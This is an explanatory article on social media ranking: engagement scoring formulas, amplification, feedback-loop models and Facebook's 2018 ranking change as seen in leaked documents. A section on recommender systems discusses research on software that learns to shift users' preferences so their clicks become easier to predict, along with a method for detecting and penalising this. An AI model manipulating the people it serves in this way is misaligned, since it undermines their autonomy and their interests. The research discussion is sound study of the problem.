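# Social media's promise to give everyone a voice, and the evidence on amplification, mobs and algorithmic ranking

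## The promise of a voice for everyone, and the move to ranked feeds

Social media platforms are online services where members of the public post text, pictures and video for other users to read, answer and share. Facebook opened in 2004, YouTube in 2005, Twitter (renamed X in 2023) in 2006, Instagram in 2010 and TikTok later that decade. These services usually open on a feed, a personal stream of posts or videos. Nearly every large platform now builds this feed with a recommender system, which is software that chooses what to show each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond.

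Social media companies first described their services as a way for anybody to speak in public, and many journalists, academics and politicians agreed. From the middle of the 2010s, critics accused the platforms of spreading hostility, helping mobs to form and letting organised propagandists reach many people cheaply. In the meantime, the services had changed. Users at first mostly saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, but software increasingly ranked those posts or picked others from accounts they didn't follow.

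### What the companies promised

When Facebook filed to sell shares to the public on 1 February 2012, its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) included a letter to investors from Mark Zuckerberg, the company's co-founder and chief executive. ABC News printed the full text as *Facebook IPO*. Zuckerberg wrote that he had built Facebook "to make the world more open and connected" and saw a huge need "to give everyone a voice". He placed Facebook in the tradition of the printing press and television. He argued that people who shared more would meet a wider range of perspectives, that officials would become more accountable, and that governments would grow more responsive to concerns people raised without intermediaries. He wrote, "These voices will increase in number and volume. They cannot be ignored." Facebook already had more than 800 million users, and he hoped to "rewire the way people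 spread and consume information".

Much of this is prediction, some of which later researchers could check. The Los Angeles Times article *Mark Zuckerberg* (2012) described the letter as either a mission statement or long-winded propaganda, depending on the reader's viewpoint.

Twitter's version put more emphasis on free speech. In January 2011 its co-founder Biz Stone and its general counsel, Alexander Macgillivray, published *The Tweets Must Flow*, which committed the company to keeping information moving "irrespective of any view we may have about the content". Their ethical reason was that almost every country recognises free expression as a human right, and their practical reason was that nobody could review more than a hundred million tweets a day. They made exceptions for illegal tweets and spam, and said they tried to keep these narrow. Later that year the chief executive, Dick Costolo,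 called Twitter "the free speech wing of the free speech party", a line that Reason (2012) recalled when the company blocked a neo-Nazi account at the request of German authorities. The block was the first use of a January 2012 policy under which Twitter (2012) would withhold material in one country and leave it up elsewhere, while promising to "defend and respect each user's voice".

### The protests of 2009 to 2011

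Several protests seemed to support the companies' claims. In June 2009 Iranians protested against the declared result of a presidential election, and Western newspapers wrote of a "Twitter revolution". The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that the service would stay up. In December 2010 a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire in Sidi Bouzid. Protests followed, and videos of them circulated on Facebook. Al Jazeera broadcast the videos to a far larger audience, and President Ben Ali fled within a month. In Egypt, organisers called for protests on 25 January 2011 through a Facebook page in memory of Khaled Said, a young man whom police had beaten to death.

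The Egyptian government began blocking Facebook and Twitter the next day and cut off the country's internet on the Friday, as The World reported at the time. *The Tweets Must Flow* appeared that same week, and commentators read it as a response to events in Egypt. The Next Web, a technology news site, wrote that Twitter "enables every citizen in the world to access this kind of information". Huge crowds came out on that Friday with the network down, so Egyptians had other ways of organising too. To many observers, the shutdown still looked like proof that the platforms mattered, since a government would hardly switch off something unimportant. Nobody at the time could say how much of the turnout the platforms had caused, and researchers measured effects of that kind only years later.

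### Optimists and sceptics

Yochai Benkler, a legal scholar, set out the theory behind this optimism in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Reaching a large audience used to take a printing press or a transmitter, and the few people who owned one decided what the public read and heard. Once a computer and an internet connection were enough, individuals and loose groups could publish without a gatekeeper's permission. Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, extended the argument to collective action in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008). He argued that cheap tools also made it easier to find like-minded people and act together. He also noted that people online publish first and filter afterwards, reversing the order publishers had followed.

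Benkler had an answer to the worry that a million speakers would drown each other out. People link to what they find worthwhile, small clusters of sites with a shared interest pick out their best material, and some of it reaches sites with large audiences. This is a reasonable account of blogging in 2006, but it relies on many separate people doing the selecting. Neither book gave much space to the possibility that one company's software would select material for a billion readers by predicting their reactions.

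Evgeny Morozov argued against the optimists in *The Net Delusion* (2011), saying that authoritarian governments learn to use the same tools for surveillance, censorship and propaganda. The Iranian authorities, for example, had put photographs of protesters online and asked the public to identify them. Few people inside Iran had used Twitter in 2009, and much of the traffic that impressed Western journalists came from abroad. Morozov also thought that cheap entertainment would keep most users away from politics. His objection holds up well as a correction to the reporting on Iran, but like the optimists' case, it is about who gains when everybody can publish.

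The promise was that everyone could publish, which did not guarantee anyone an audience. In his letter, Zuckerberg called people's control over what they share a fundamental principle, but he did not mention control over what they see, or News Feed, where Facebook's users were reading each other's posts by 2012. Attention was scarce even without algorithmic ranking. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites a dataset of Twitter posts from before the company ranked its timeline, in which fewer than 1 tweet in 100,000 received 1,000 retweets.

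### How feeds came to be ranked

Until September 2006, Facebook users had to visit their friends' profiles one at a time to see what they were doing. News Feed delivered the updates to the user's home page. Kessler (2026) writes in *How Facebook's News Feed introduced the age of the algorithm* that the company's internal data had suggested that growth had stopped, and that News Feed was the remedy. Users were furious, mostly about privacy. A change of relationship status that a few visitors might once have noticed now went to every friend. Kessler reports that tens of thousands of users joined a protest group, whereas a Facebook executive quoted by Fortune (2016) remembered a group of more than a million. A Saylor Academy textbook explains that the protest grew so fast partly because of News Feed itself. When a student joined a group against the feed, the feed notified all the student's friends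 and gave them a link to join. Facebook (2006) added privacy controls within days and kept the product, because its engineers could see that people were spending more time on the site.

Facebook's News Feed began as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity, and a series of changes had turned it into a real-time stream by March 2009, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009). This differs from the common account, in which feeds were chronological until an algorithm took over. In October 2009, Facebook split the feed into Live Feed, which showed recent stories, and News Feed, which showed popular ones. Facebook's *Simplifying the Stream* (2009) told developers that an algorithm chose the popular stories based partly on likes and comments. A Facebook engineer quoted in eWeek's *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage*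 said that another factor was how likely the user was to interact with the story.

Many of those counts came from the like button, which Facebook had introduced eight months earlier, on 9 February 2009. Zuckerberg had resisted it for nearly two years, Fortune (2025) reports. One of his fears was that people would click instead of commenting. New Statesman (2015) reports that comments rose in tests, because likes pushed popular posts up the feed, where more people saw them. Twitter began rolling out its retweet button in November 2009, hoping that interesting news would spread quickly to those who wanted it, The Next Web's *Project Retweet has begun* (2009) reported. Users had been copying each other's tweets by hand, and the button let them forward a post to all their followers with one click.

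By 2010 Facebook was ordering stories with a formula called EdgeRank. In outline, going by Narayanan's description, it ran:

priority = affinity × weight of the item type ÷ age of the item

Affinity was an estimate of how much the user wanted to hear from the poster, based partly on signs such as recent contact between them. The weights reflected engineers' judgement of which kinds of item people found engaging, and photographs were weighted above text. To use invented numbers, a close friend's photograph from twelve hours ago (affinity 8, weight 3) scores 2 and an acquaintance's text post from an hour ago (affinity 1, weight 1) scores 1, so the older item comes first. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past behaviour, soon replaced this system that engineers had set by hand.

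YouTube had been ranking suggested videos by the clicks they attracted, and creators responded with misleading or sexualised preview images. In March 2012 the company began to favour videos that people actually watched. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that daily views fell by about 20% in a single day. YouTube told creators that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including time spent on later videos, and that more watching signalled happier viewers. The company seems to have found this last assumption inadequate, since a spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that it changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured partly through surveys.

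Twitter and Instagram moved to ranked feeds within weeks of each other in 2016. In February, Twitter announced in *Never miss important Tweets from people you follow* that the tweets a user was "most likely to care about" would appear at the top, at first for those who opted in and then for everyone who did not opt out. The company noted that people who had the feature on tweeted and retweeted more. London's transport authority had used Twitter to warn passengers of delays. It kept its account and followers, but it was no longer confident about what they would see and when. Fortune (2016) reported that the authority told followers it would cut back on minor alerts because it could no longer rely on tweets arriving in sequence.

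In March, Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) justified its own change by saying that people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Every post would still be there, in a different order. But for someone who reads only the first third of a feed, the order determines which posts they see. Many users did not know that feeds were sorted this way. Rao (2016) cites a University of Illinois study in which about 60% of Facebook users did not know that the company filtered their feed, though that study had only 40 participants.

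In June 2017, Facebook changed its mission from making the world "more open and connected" to giving people the power to build community and "bring the world closer together". Zuckerberg said at the time that the company had once assumed that giving people a voice and connecting them would improve the world by itself, but now thought it had to do more. Facebook introduced a new ranking formula in 2018.

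TikTok moved furthest from the early design. Its main screen, the For You feed, includes videos from people the user has never heard of. TikTok (2020) wrote that the ranking uses likes, shares, comments and follows, and treats watching a longer video to the end as a strong sign of interest. An account's follower count is not a direct factor. In one respect this fulfils the old promise more fully, since an unknown person's first video can reach millions. It also makes creators more dependent on the software than bloggers were, because a following built up over years is little guarantee of an audience.

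### Engagement, amplification and the baseline

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Narayanan explains that platforms rank by it because they can record a response, or the lack of one, to every post they show. A company may also care about revenue, contented users or even civic life, but its software can't use those goals to choose which of two posts to show one person at a given moment.

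Engagement-based ranking orders a feed by how much engagement each post is predicted to get. The system first cuts the available posts to a few hundred candidates. It then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each one, based on how similar users responded to similar posts, and sorts the posts by that estimate. Finally, it makes adjustments, for instance so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen. The predictions are poor for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But over millions of people, the system is good at finding posts that many will respond to.

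Platforms also measure different kinds of engagement. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) compared five platforms and argues that those built around viewing time, such as YouTube, tend to recommend milder material than those built around comments and shares, because people cut intense experiences short. If that is right, a finding about Twitter may not apply to YouTube.

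Amplification is the extra exposure a ranking gives an item compared with a stated baseline. A common baseline is the chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Twitter made an unusually clean comparison possible by keeping 1% of its users on the chronological feed after 2016. Researchers could divide the share of ranked-feed users reached by a set of tweets by the share of chronological-feed users reached. If the tweets reach 6% of the first group and 4% of the second, the amplification ratio is 1.5.

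Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, doubt that lawmakers can rely on the word as heavily as they do. A chronological feed is also biased, because it gives more exposure to whoever posts most often, and it doesn't filter out spam. On YouTube, a list of every new video, newest first, would be useless, so there is no obvious baseline for comparison. People also post differently when the ranking changes, which makes it hard to reconstruct what would have happened without the algorithm. These are good reasons to distrust a claim that an algorithm "amplified" something, unless the claim rests on a measurement with a stated baseline.

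### Access, sharing and ranking

People arguing about social media confuse three things that a platform can provide. Access is the ability to publish a post that followers or people searching can find. Sharing tools let readers forward the post to their own contacts, who may forward it again. Ranking is how the software determines who sees the post and how high up it appears.

Suppose a nurse with sixty followers posts a video of an overcrowded ward. If the platform only lets people post, the video reaches those sixty followers. If it also has a share button, people may pass the video from one ward to the next and on to a national newspaper, without any algorithm. If the platform also ranks posts, strangers who have watched other hospital videos may see it within the hour, or the nurse's own followers may never see it.

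Access, sharing and ranking arrived at different times. Iranians in 2009 had Twitter without a retweet button. Egyptians in 2011 had the button, but Twitter did not rank its timeline until 2016. The tweets from those protests are therefore evidence about access and sharing, but not about the benefits or harms of ranking. Facebook is a more mixed case because it was already ranking its feed. Harms can also arise without ranking. Stray and colleagues point out that rumours can spread quickly through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where users do all the amplifying themselves.

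A platform can also change its ranking without changing people's ability to post or share. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared reactions to news outlets' posts with reactions to posts from restaurant chains, shops and sports leagues, which served as a reference point. Fewer people saw the news, although outlets could still post it and their readers could still share it.

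Sharing and ranking interact, however. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and lowered the chance that each user would notice it. A 10% cut made almost no difference to the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold because sharing died out early. The exact figures come from a toy model, but the problem applies to real experiments. A study that reorders the feeds of a few thousand volunteers leaves everyone else's feed unchanged, so it can miss how ranking affects the spread of posts from person to person.

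## Theory: why ranking by engagement can promote what people do not want

Engagement-based ranking favours posts that people are likely to react to, but people react for many reasons besides being glad to have seen a post. Most of the theory in this area is an attempt to explain when the difference between reacting and being glad matters. The difference is easiest to see in the arithmetic that turns predicted reactions into a score.

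### How a feed scores a post

The best-documented case is Twitter's For You timeline, because the company published much of the code behind it on 31 March 2023. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, set out how it worked. The software started with about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. It predicted each kind of reaction separately, including likes, retweets, replies and complaints, then multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results:

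score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The probabilities are forecasts, and more data can make them more accurate. The company chooses the weights, which set how much each reaction counts.

In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Narayanan called Twitter's disclosure the first time a major platform had published its engagement formula. Twitter stored the weights outside the code because it changed them often, and published them separately. A like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1 and a reply for 13.5. Negative feedback, such as asking to see less of something, counted for −74 and a report for −369, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

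Suppose a pleasant post has a 10% chance of getting a like and a 0.5% chance of getting a reply, while a provocative post has a 3% chance of each.

pleasant post: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.005) = 0.1175

provoking post: (0.5 × 0.03) + (13.5 × 0.03) = 0.42

The provoking post ranks far higher, although fewer than a third as many people would like it. Suppose that 0.5% of viewers would ask to see less of it, and that nobody would complain about the pleasant one. At a weight of −74, those complaints lower the provoking post's score by 0.37, to 0.05. The pleasant post overtakes it once about 0.4% of viewers, or one in 250, complain. The formula therefore does not favor provocation in itself, but it ranks the provoking post higher when annoyed people reply without complaining, because the software then counts their annoyance as interest.

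X (formerly Twitter) published a newer set of weights in 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the newer code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will act. The formula never counts the likes or reports a post has already received, so people were wrong to divide the penalty for a report by the value of a like and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the total. In the example above, the pleasant post gets 0.05 from likes and about 0.07 from replies, even though a reply's weight is 27 times a like's.

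### What X has published since 2023

For more than three years, outsiders had only the 2023 weights. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the recommendation code that X released in September 2025 from the finished timeline back to its inputs. They found 30 weights, all set to zero by default because X set the real values outside the release. X released a rewritten system in January 2026, again without the weights (VentureBeat, *X open sources its algorithm*). On 13 August 2026 X released the weights along with a much larger body of code, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table compares the old values with the new ones, which come from Social Media Today's summary of a Business Insider reporter's reading.

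| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" or similar feedback | −74 | −43 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the new weights, the pleasant post scores 0.075 and the provoking one 0.165, a much smaller gap than before. If 0.5% of viewers choose "not interested", the provoking post falls to −0.05 and ranks below the pleasant one. The order of the two posts therefore depends on weights that a company can change in an afternoon.

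X's staff seem to have reached a similar view of replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, or posts designed to make readers angry. X responded by giving replies more weight on posts by friends. Bier said that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, which outsiders can't check from the code. He called the change a "15x boost", but JOPR found a bonus of 15 added to the usual 5 when two accounts follow each other, which makes the reply weight 20, four times the normal value.

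X kept replies as a signal but changed whose posts benefited from them. In the worked example, a friend's pleasant post would now score 0.15. The system also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so a stranger's provoking post would drop from 0.165 to about 0.12, even if nobody complained, and the friend's post would come first.

All this describes how posts are scored, not how many people see them. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan pointed out that their reach could have risen by less or more than that, because reach depends on how people respond and how the system responds in turn. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code, a limit that Bekavac and Mayer stress and that Slashdot readers raised within minutes.

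### Users who want two things at once

The worked example assumes that a reply can be a sign of displeasure. A broader version of the argument concerns the difference between stated preferences (what people say they want to see) and revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). Engagement ranking relies almost exclusively on revealed preferences. These can mislead because people sometimes stay up scrolling later than they want to, although economists often have good reasons for trusting what people do over what they say.

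In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable material and found the result more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. They still kept some posts only because the person would enjoy them. The researchers excluded volunteers whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the interviews show what the conflict is like but give little evidence of how common it is. People may also have better intentions when designing a feed for someone else than when choosing their own.

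Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled this everyday conflict formally in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They assume that a user has two sets of preferences. An impulsive side responds to the next item on the screen, while a reflective side weighs the whole visit against other uses of the time. They also assume an altruistic platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe nothing except their behaviour. This rules out greed as an explanation, so if such a platform still goes wrong, the fault must lie in what it infers from the data.

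A simplified version with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a visit is worth 3 units to the user's reflective side, each item takes up time worth half a unit, and after every item there is a fixed chance that impulse leads the user to view another. If the chance is 50%, the average visit lasts two items and leaves the user 2 units better off. At 80% it lasts five items, and the gain shrinks to half a unit. At 90% it lasts ten items and leaves the user 2 units worse off. A company that looked only at the length of visits would see steady improvement from two items to ten, even though users who recognised the pattern would then delete the app.

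In their fuller model, Kleinberg and his co-authors derive both long sessions that give users very little and engagement that climbs until people abruptly quit. They also show that engagement can rise because the content has become more worthwhile, in which case users are happier too. Whether users benefit depends on which features of the content the platform changes to increase engagement, and they characterise the kinds of content for which more engagement fails to make users better off. YouTube's assumption in 2012 that more watching signalled happier viewers could therefore hold for some changes to the ranking and not others. The model does not show how often real platforms increase engagement without making users better off. Finding that out requires asking users or giving them a real chance to choose.

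### Can better weights solve the problem?

Li and Gao argue that giving considered reactions more weight than impulsive ones doesn't work well as long as the system adds everything up. They class likes and retweets as fast reactions, because one click is enough, and replies and quotations as slow ones, because people have to write something. In a weighted sum, enough fast reactions can always make up for a lack of slow ones, so no choice of weights can make a reply a requirement. At the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like added as much to a post's score as a rise of one point in the predicted chance of a reply, however few replies the post was likely to get. Li and Gao prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates of this sort puts posts in the same order as some weighted sum.

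They tested the consequences on 40 million tweets from the 2024 US election campaign, labelling tweets as low or high in credibility by the reliability of the websites they linked to. They counted replies, retweets and quotations, and compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of that total on low-credibility tweets and 46% on high-credibility ones. They then built a simplified version of the 2023 ranking system and ran simulated tweets through it with 2,083 sets of weights. About 74% of these sets moved exposure towards low-credibility tweets compared with the published weights. X's lower reply weight from 2026 made no clear difference.

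A threshold did help. It scaled down a tweet's score unless the software predicted enough replies and quotations. At a strict setting, it reduced the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8%, which is a modest gain. Low-credibility tweets also had less reach to begin with than the phrase "misinformation spreads faster" might suggest. On average, they received only about a third as many views as high-credibility tweets in the collection. Li and Gao claim that low-credibility tweets do better under a weighted sum than they would if the ranking required slow reactions.

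Their classification is hard to reconcile with Bier's account of ragebait. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, while Bier thought people saw posts that angered them mainly because the algorithm predicted they would reply. They could both be right, because they are describing different material. People may retweet a dubious news link without reading it and post hundreds of replies to a politician's insult. In that case, a threshold based on replies would hold back the link and let the insult through. A platform would need to look at what the replies said, or ask people whether they were glad to have seen the post.

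### The loop between behaviour and ranking

The software learns its predictions from people's past behaviour, and people can only react to what it has shown them. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, Journal of Public Economics, 2026) models this feedback loop.

In the model, people try to learn the true value of something, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with a private impression, and both these impressions and the available news items are scattered around the true value. Most people prefer to click on items from their own side of the question, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top. Some readers also endorse an item they have clicked on, by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to their own view. People with extreme views endorse more readily than moderates. The platform then ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1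 point, and a click with an endorsement adds 1 + η, where η (eta) is the extra weight on endorsements.

After many rounds, the clicks that go to items taking a given position are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × chance of endorsement) × share of items taking that position

Suppose there are six moderate items for every extreme one, and readers endorse moderate items 10% of the time and extreme ones 40%. With η at zero, moderate items get six times as many clicks in total. With η at 10, the first bracket is 2 for moderate items and 5 for extreme ones, so the ratio falls to 2.4 to 1. This happens without anyone changing their opinions, because a small group of keen endorsers moves the items they like up the page, where everyone else is more likely to click on them.

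Germano and his co-authors prove that raising η increases engagement, the distance between what the two sides read, and the average distance of what people read from the truth. They call the last of these misinformation, so the term covers honest but one-sided reporting as well as fabrication. They also consider personalised rankings, in which people on one side have more influence over what others on that side see. Personalisation drives the sides further apart and raises engagement, but leaves the average distance from the truth about the same.

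The harm in this model comes from letting one person's endorsement rearrange another person's feed, not from a taste for agreeable news. People have that taste even when η is zero, but it then affects nobody else's feed. The paper therefore suggests a tax on each endorsement, on the same logic as a pollution tax. A platform that had to pay for likes and shares would give them less weight.

The model's result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people with extreme views endorse more items, and the paper cites a good deal of research on online behaviour to support it. The second, used in the proofs, is that the truth lies on the dividing line between the two camps, which makes extreme items inaccurate by definition. On a question where one camp is right, a ranking that favoured its keenest supporters might bring readers closer to the truth, although it could still push the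 camps apart. The paper reports that surveys from Italy and the United States around Facebook's 2018 ranking change fit the model's predictions about polarisation, but much else in politics changed around that time.

### Do recommender systems learn to change people?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that software built to maximise clicks can succeed in two ways. It can learn what people like, or it can change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm could push users towards extremes without anyone intending it and without any concept of politics.

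Whether this follows depends on how far ahead the system optimises. Suppose a user has a 10% chance each day of clicking on a cooking video and a 2% chance of clicking on a conspiracy video, but after 20 days of seeing conspiracy videos would acquire a taste for them and click 20% of the time. A system that maximises today's clicks shows the cooking video every day and gets an average of 10 clicks in 100 days. A system that maximises clicks over the whole period could do better by showing conspiracy videos from the start, which would get an average of 0.4 clicks in the first 20 days and 16 in the next 80. Only the second system gains by showing videos that get fewer clicks at first but change the user's tastes.

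Short-term systems can still change people. Someone who sees a lot of football because of a few early clicks may well become a football fan, and the loop in the previous model could move opinions if people came to believe what they read. But a short-term system gets no reward for these side effects, whereas in Russell's argument the strategy earns more reward because it changes the user.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proposes a way for designers to check for this problem before releasing a system. The method uses records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences develop, then predicts how those preferences would change under a new recommender. Designers can compare the prediction with a standard they consider safe, such as how the same users' preferences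 would have changed without the system's interference, and penalise the recommender for departing from it. In simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Adding the penalty prevented this while still producing engagement.

The users in those experiments were simulated because the researchers had to know their true preferences to check the estimates. The work shows that a system has an incentive to change what people want if it can influence their preferences and optimises over a long enough period, and that designers can counter this incentive. It does not show that Facebook's or TikTok's software has learned to change users' preferences.

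The published evidence on deployed systems is mixed on the first of those conditions. X's scoring formula adds up predictions about reactions to a single post and gives no weight to how the user may change over the following month. But Google researchers reported in 2019 that they had used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards that may arrive later, to recommend videos on YouTube. Long-horizon optimisation was therefore in use, though a system that optimises over one evening's viewing has much less scope to change someone's politics than one that optimises over a year. A company can also select for changes in its users more slowly, even when its ranking software predicts only the next reaction, because engineers test new weights on some users and keep those that increase use. Establishing Russell's claim would require evidence that a platform's system changed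 what people wanted, and that it did so because the change made them more profitable to predict. Published research has not shown this for any large social media platform.

### Similar problems without engagement ranking

All these arguments give ranking a leading role. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam simulated a small platform without it. The platform had 500 users, each played by a large language model with a profile based on American survey data. They could write posts, repost other users' posts and follow each other, but no software predicted what each of them would respond to.

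Three familiar problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed others with the same politics, a small minority received most of the attention, and strongly partisan users gained more followers and reposts than moderates. Larooij and Törnberg trace these results to reposting. Users tended to repost partisan material, and some of the people who saw the reposts then followed the original writers. Each new follower gave the next partisan post a larger audience, so the network of followers came to amplify partisan material, an effect critics usually blame on the algorithm.

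They then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and a ranking that favoured posts with appeal across party lines. The benefits were modest. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme posts. This counts against the assumption that chronological feeds are healthy and that ranking is what causes the harm.

The experiment challenges the belief that removing engagement ranking would solve these problems. Sharing and following can produce an unequal and partisan network by themselves, at least among users who behave like those in the experiment. Ranking may still be harmful, because showing that one cause is sufficient doesn't rule out another.

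That last condition is a serious one. A simulation lets researchers switch off one part of a system while holding the rest constant, which is hard to do on a real platform, and it can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result. But it can't show that the assumptions are true or that the effect is as large in real life. Language models have learned from huge amounts of text, including arguments on social media, so one told to play a Republican or a Democrat may produce a caricature. It may then repost in a more partisan way than real people, many of whom use these services mainly for sport, jokes and news of their friends.

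Researchers can reduce the doubt by comparing a simulation with records of real behaviour. Li and Gao did this for their rebuilt Twitter ranking. In their simulation, low-credibility tweets got 37% as much exposure on average as high-credibility ones, while the real figure was 33%. But they held users' habits fixed and did not retrain the ranking on its own results, so their findings cover only the immediate effect of a new formula, not the loop that Germano and his co-authors describe. Larooij and Törnberg's simulation includes a loop, but its users are invented. Their result implies that moving users to a chronological feed should leave most of the partisan sorting in place and may show them more extreme posts, which researchers can test on real people. Other researchers, including the Stanford scholars who audited X (Stanford University, 2026), have checked the theory's central prediction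 against real feeds.

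## What company records and court cases show

Social media companies could test these theories long before outsiders could, because they set the ranking weights and recorded how people reacted. They seldom published what they found. Most of it became public after employees leaked documents or spoke to reporters, or after plaintiffs obtained company files for a lawsuit. These records are good evidence of what staff believed and what executives decided. A few also report what a company measured after changing its ranking, which is better evidence of what ranking does.

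### Early doubts about growth and sharing

In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president who had helped to build News Feed, posted a memo to colleagues titled "The Ugly". He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death, through bullying or a terrorist attack planned on Facebook, and that the company connected people anyway. He wrote that anything that let it connect more people more often was "de facto good", and that this justified questionable ways of gaining users, such as importing people's contacts. BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth replied that he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook strongly disagreed with it.

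The memo is about recruiting users, not ranking posts, and one executive's provocation is weak evidence of company policy. But the memo does show that senior staff were aware of the harms of growth a year before Facebook changed its mission.

Chris Wetherell, the developer who led the team behind Twitter's retweet button, came to regret his work. Users who copied tweets by hand had to look at what they were passing on, and the button removed that pause. In 2019 he told BuzzFeed News that he remembered watching Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and thinking, "We might have just handed a 4-year-old a loaded weapon." He was looking back over several years and offered no measurements. Twitter did not rank its timeline in 2014, so his regret is about sharing tools, and a chronological feed would not have addressed it.

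### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The fullest record of a ranking change comes from Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021, then gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the US financial regulator. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to reconstruct how the company came to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

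Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, saying research had shown that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends and family. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Staff memos and training videos gave a second reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and the company feared that users would eventually leave.

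Facebook's answer was a points system for the interactions a post produced:

- A like earned 1 point.
- A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned 5.
- A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30.

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about what its ranking system rewarded. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that almost all white people were supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant and none of the shares included text, the post would have earned 545,000 points before multipliers, the same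 as 545,000 likes. Peretti said that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while their articles on self-care and animals reached few people.

By the company's own measures, the change did much of what it was meant to do. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. The company had increased interaction without making people happier with what they saw, the outcome Kleinberg and his co-authors describe.

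### What staff found and what they proposed

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to reshares, which they found unusually likely to contain misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content. Political parties told the company's researchers that they had adapted to the new algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative as a result. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are second-hand accounts from people who may have preferred to blame software for their own choices, and Peretti too had a commercial interest in the ranking. The accounts matter more alongside the company's data, because publishers and politicians described the same incentive that Facebook's analysts saw in the reshares.

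*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the Haugen documents to trace a longer argument over Facebook's reaction emojis. From 2017 Facebook counted every reaction, including "angry", as five likes. A staff member soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. Zuckerberg had told a user that people could click "angry" to show they disliked something, although the click would bring them more of it. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

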